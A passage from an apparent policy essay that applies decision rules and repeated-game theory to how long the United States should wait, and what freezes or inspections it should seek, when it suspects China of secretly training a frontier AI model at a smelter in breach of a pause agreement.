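Suppose the United States initially puts the probability of a breach at 30 percent, and then an electrician who worked at the smelter reports seeing long rows of computer racks. If such a report is 5.4 times as likely when there is a secret cluster as when there isn't, the odds of a breach rise from 3:7 to about 7:3, a probability of about 70 percent. The longest worthwhile wait then drops from 70 days to 13. A single credible witness could therefore make a reasonable timetable too slow in the middle of a case.

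Much of the available evidence would be weaker. A government might suspect secret training because its rival's public models were suddenly improving faster. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such accelerations on simulated test scores. With moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with a breach as without one. Such an alarm would raise a 30 percent probability of a breach to about 53 percent and cut the wait from 70 days to 27.

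The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on where it is found. Parshall found that only six of 796 large buildings in a sample of metered buildings drew power as steadily as a cluster running around the clock. A steady draw in an office block would therefore be strong evidence of hidden chips, though not of what they were doing. It would not be evidence of chips at a smelter, because smelters also run continuously.

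### Where the rule is too simple

So far the hearing has never cleared a guilty party. A careful cheat might move the chips before inspectors arrive, and the commission might then announce that it had found no breach. Let b be the chance of this and L the further loss if the United States keeps pausing because it believes the ruling. The rule becomes

p · r · d + p · b · L < (1 − p) · a · C

If the commission clears one guilty party in ten and the cheating then continues for another 100 days, L is 200. The 70-day limit falls to 60, and the 13-day limit to about three. In the case where the United States is 70 percent sure of a breach and the hearing seldom clears the innocent, it should not wait at all. A commission that sometimes clears the guilty is therefore of little use to a government that already strongly suspects a breach.

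The loss is also unlikely to accumulate evenly. A half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, so most of the damage from the secret run would come near its end. Suppose the United States loses 58 units if the model is finished, equal to 29 days at two a day, and nothing if it isn't. A government with a 30 percent suspicion should still wait for the whole hearing, because the expected loss from waiting is about 17 and the expected benefit is 42. With a 70 percent suspicion, the loss is about 41 and the benefit only 18, so waiting makes sense only if the ruling will come before the run ends. To estimate when that will be, the government needs to know when the run began and whether the smelter has 20,000 chips or 100,000.

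Governments would also learn from a hearing while they waited, and this could change how much longer it was worth waiting. Suppose a 35-day hearing has a 60 percent chance of clearing China if it is innocent, and 50 of those 60 points come in the first ten days, when inspectors check serial numbers and visit the site. At the start, the hearing is well within the 70-day limit. But if China still hasn't been cleared by day ten, the chance of a breach has risen from 30 to 46 percent, and the rest of the hearing has only a 20 percent chance of clearing China if it is innocent. The longest worthwhile wait is now about 12 more days, but the hearing has 25 left. A commission should do its most revealing checks first, and each extension should depend on what the next step could still reveal.

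The rule counts only a government's own losses and leaves out the harm to everyone else if two dangerous models exist instead of one. A government that gave that harm full weight would set C higher and wait longer.

### Noisy monitoring and judges without power

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem, in which the members of a cartel promise to limit production but can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats and also when demand is weak. The cartel can survive if every member responds to a low enough price with a price war of fixed length and then goes back to cooperating. In the resulting equilibrium nobody cheats, but weak demand still sets off occasional price wars. If members ignored low prices because they trusted one another, cheating would become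 profitable.

Two governments both keeping to a pause might likewise sometimes have to carry out a penalty over a false alarm. The cartel's penalty works because it ends and the members can start cooperating again. Withholding chip deliveries for three months would be similar, but training a frontier model as a penalty would not, because the knowledge gained would remain after the penalty ended.

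Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) that partners who care enough about the future can cooperate better when they receive reports less often. A longer record makes it easier to tell cheating from bad luck, so they punish fewer innocent partners. This is a reason to collect minor suspicions, such as small errors in chip inventories, and review them every few months. The same reasoning doesn't justify waiting to review a possible frontier run, since one successful breach might leave no future in which to cooperate.

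A body that only provides information can still keep people honest. Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about medieval trade fairs in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). Merchants often dealt with strangers, and the judges who settled their disputes could not force a cheat to pay. But a merchant could ask a judge whether a new partner had left an earlier judgment unpaid, and refuse to deal with anyone who had, so cheats lost future customers. In their model, honest trade survives as long as merchants find the information worth paying for and those tempted to cheat value future trade enough.

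A joint commission with no power to punish could help in the same way, by telling each government something it could not reliably find out alone. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A dishonest merchant had many possible trading partners, while the United States and China have only each other. The merchant also gained little from cheating once compared with the value of a lifetime of trade, whereas a government might expect a secret model to give it a permanent advantage.

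A late ruling also deters less. In a standard result from the theory of inspections, which Parshall uses, a rational state cheats only if

P(caught) × penalty < (1 − P(caught)) × gain

If a cheat who is caught loses the gain, and the penalty equals that gain, a chance of detection above 50 percent is enough to deter. But if the ruling comes after the model is finished, the cheat keeps the gain even if caught. The stricter rule given earlier for challenge inspections then applies, and the chance of being caught times the penalty must exceed the whole gain. If the penalty only equals the gain, even certain detection would not be enough. The agreement would need either a much larger penalty or a way to stop the run before the ruling.

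### Freezing the suspected site

The simplest way to gain time is to stop the suspected chips while the commission investigates. If a verified freeze cut the daily loss r from 2 to 0.2, the 13-day limit would rise to 129 days and the four-day limit to 43. The commission could then hold a 35-day hearing even when suspicion was high.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an operator must switch off declared chips if the agreement's technical staff can't get enough assurance that the chips are doing permitted work. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep checking that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a full shutdown reliable even where other checks fail, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data center from one point. A rival could partly confirm the shutdown from space, since a building full of idle chips gives off much less heat.

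The smelter is a harder case because molten aluminum begins to solidify in the pots if the power stays off for more than a few hours, and restarting the plant can take months. Even if China were innocent, it would have a strong reason to refuse a blackout. Inspectors would instead have to go in, find any chips and disconnect only those. Satellites couldn't confirm that the chips were off, because the smelter's heat would mask the change. A freeze at a hidden site therefore requires nearly as much access as an inspection.

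China could refuse that access, since the draft lets either power block an inspection on its own territory. Either power could also veto a decision by the technical staff to switch off a declared site. A site's owner might also resist. An American company, for example, could go to court, and the US government might then be unable to carry out a freeze it had promised.

A less drastic freeze would give innocent operators less reason to refuse. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than serving customers does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and allowing only very slow ones between groups. The operator could still answer customers' requests but could not efficiently train a large model across the cluster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers with physical access could impose this limit with minor changes to existing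 equipment. The limit is less secure against scattered training, because sites that exchange updates only occasionally need much less bandwidth. Parshall assumes connections of one gigabit a second for most of the scattered runs, so the limit would have to be very tight, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a cable.

Power meters could help inspectors watch a cluster that stayed on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in a 2026 study, which Parshall cites, that training and inference draw power in different patterns over time, which show up at a facility's meter. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work this way if a state was trying to disguise it. Since an operator could try to make its power use look ordinary, a meter reading would be a better reason to inspect more closely than to clear anyone.

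Even a complete freeze might not end the run. Before the inspectors arrived, the operator could send the partly trained model to another site and continue training there. If the project had used four sites with 5,000 chips each, freezing one would leave the other three running. The daily loss would fall from 2 to about 1.5, and the 13-day limit would rise only to about 17. The United States would need to know that the smelter held all or most of the suspected project before it gave up much time in exchange for a freeze there.

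The time limit for a freeze should be much shorter than for a ruling, because a demand to stop certain chips requires only reasonable suspicion, and a mistaken freeze does far less damage than a mistaken resumption. The agreement could give the accused side 24 hours to either switch the chips off or slow their connections, with inspectors present in either case. If it refused both, the complaining side would have no reason to assume that r had fallen and wait for the rest of the hearing.
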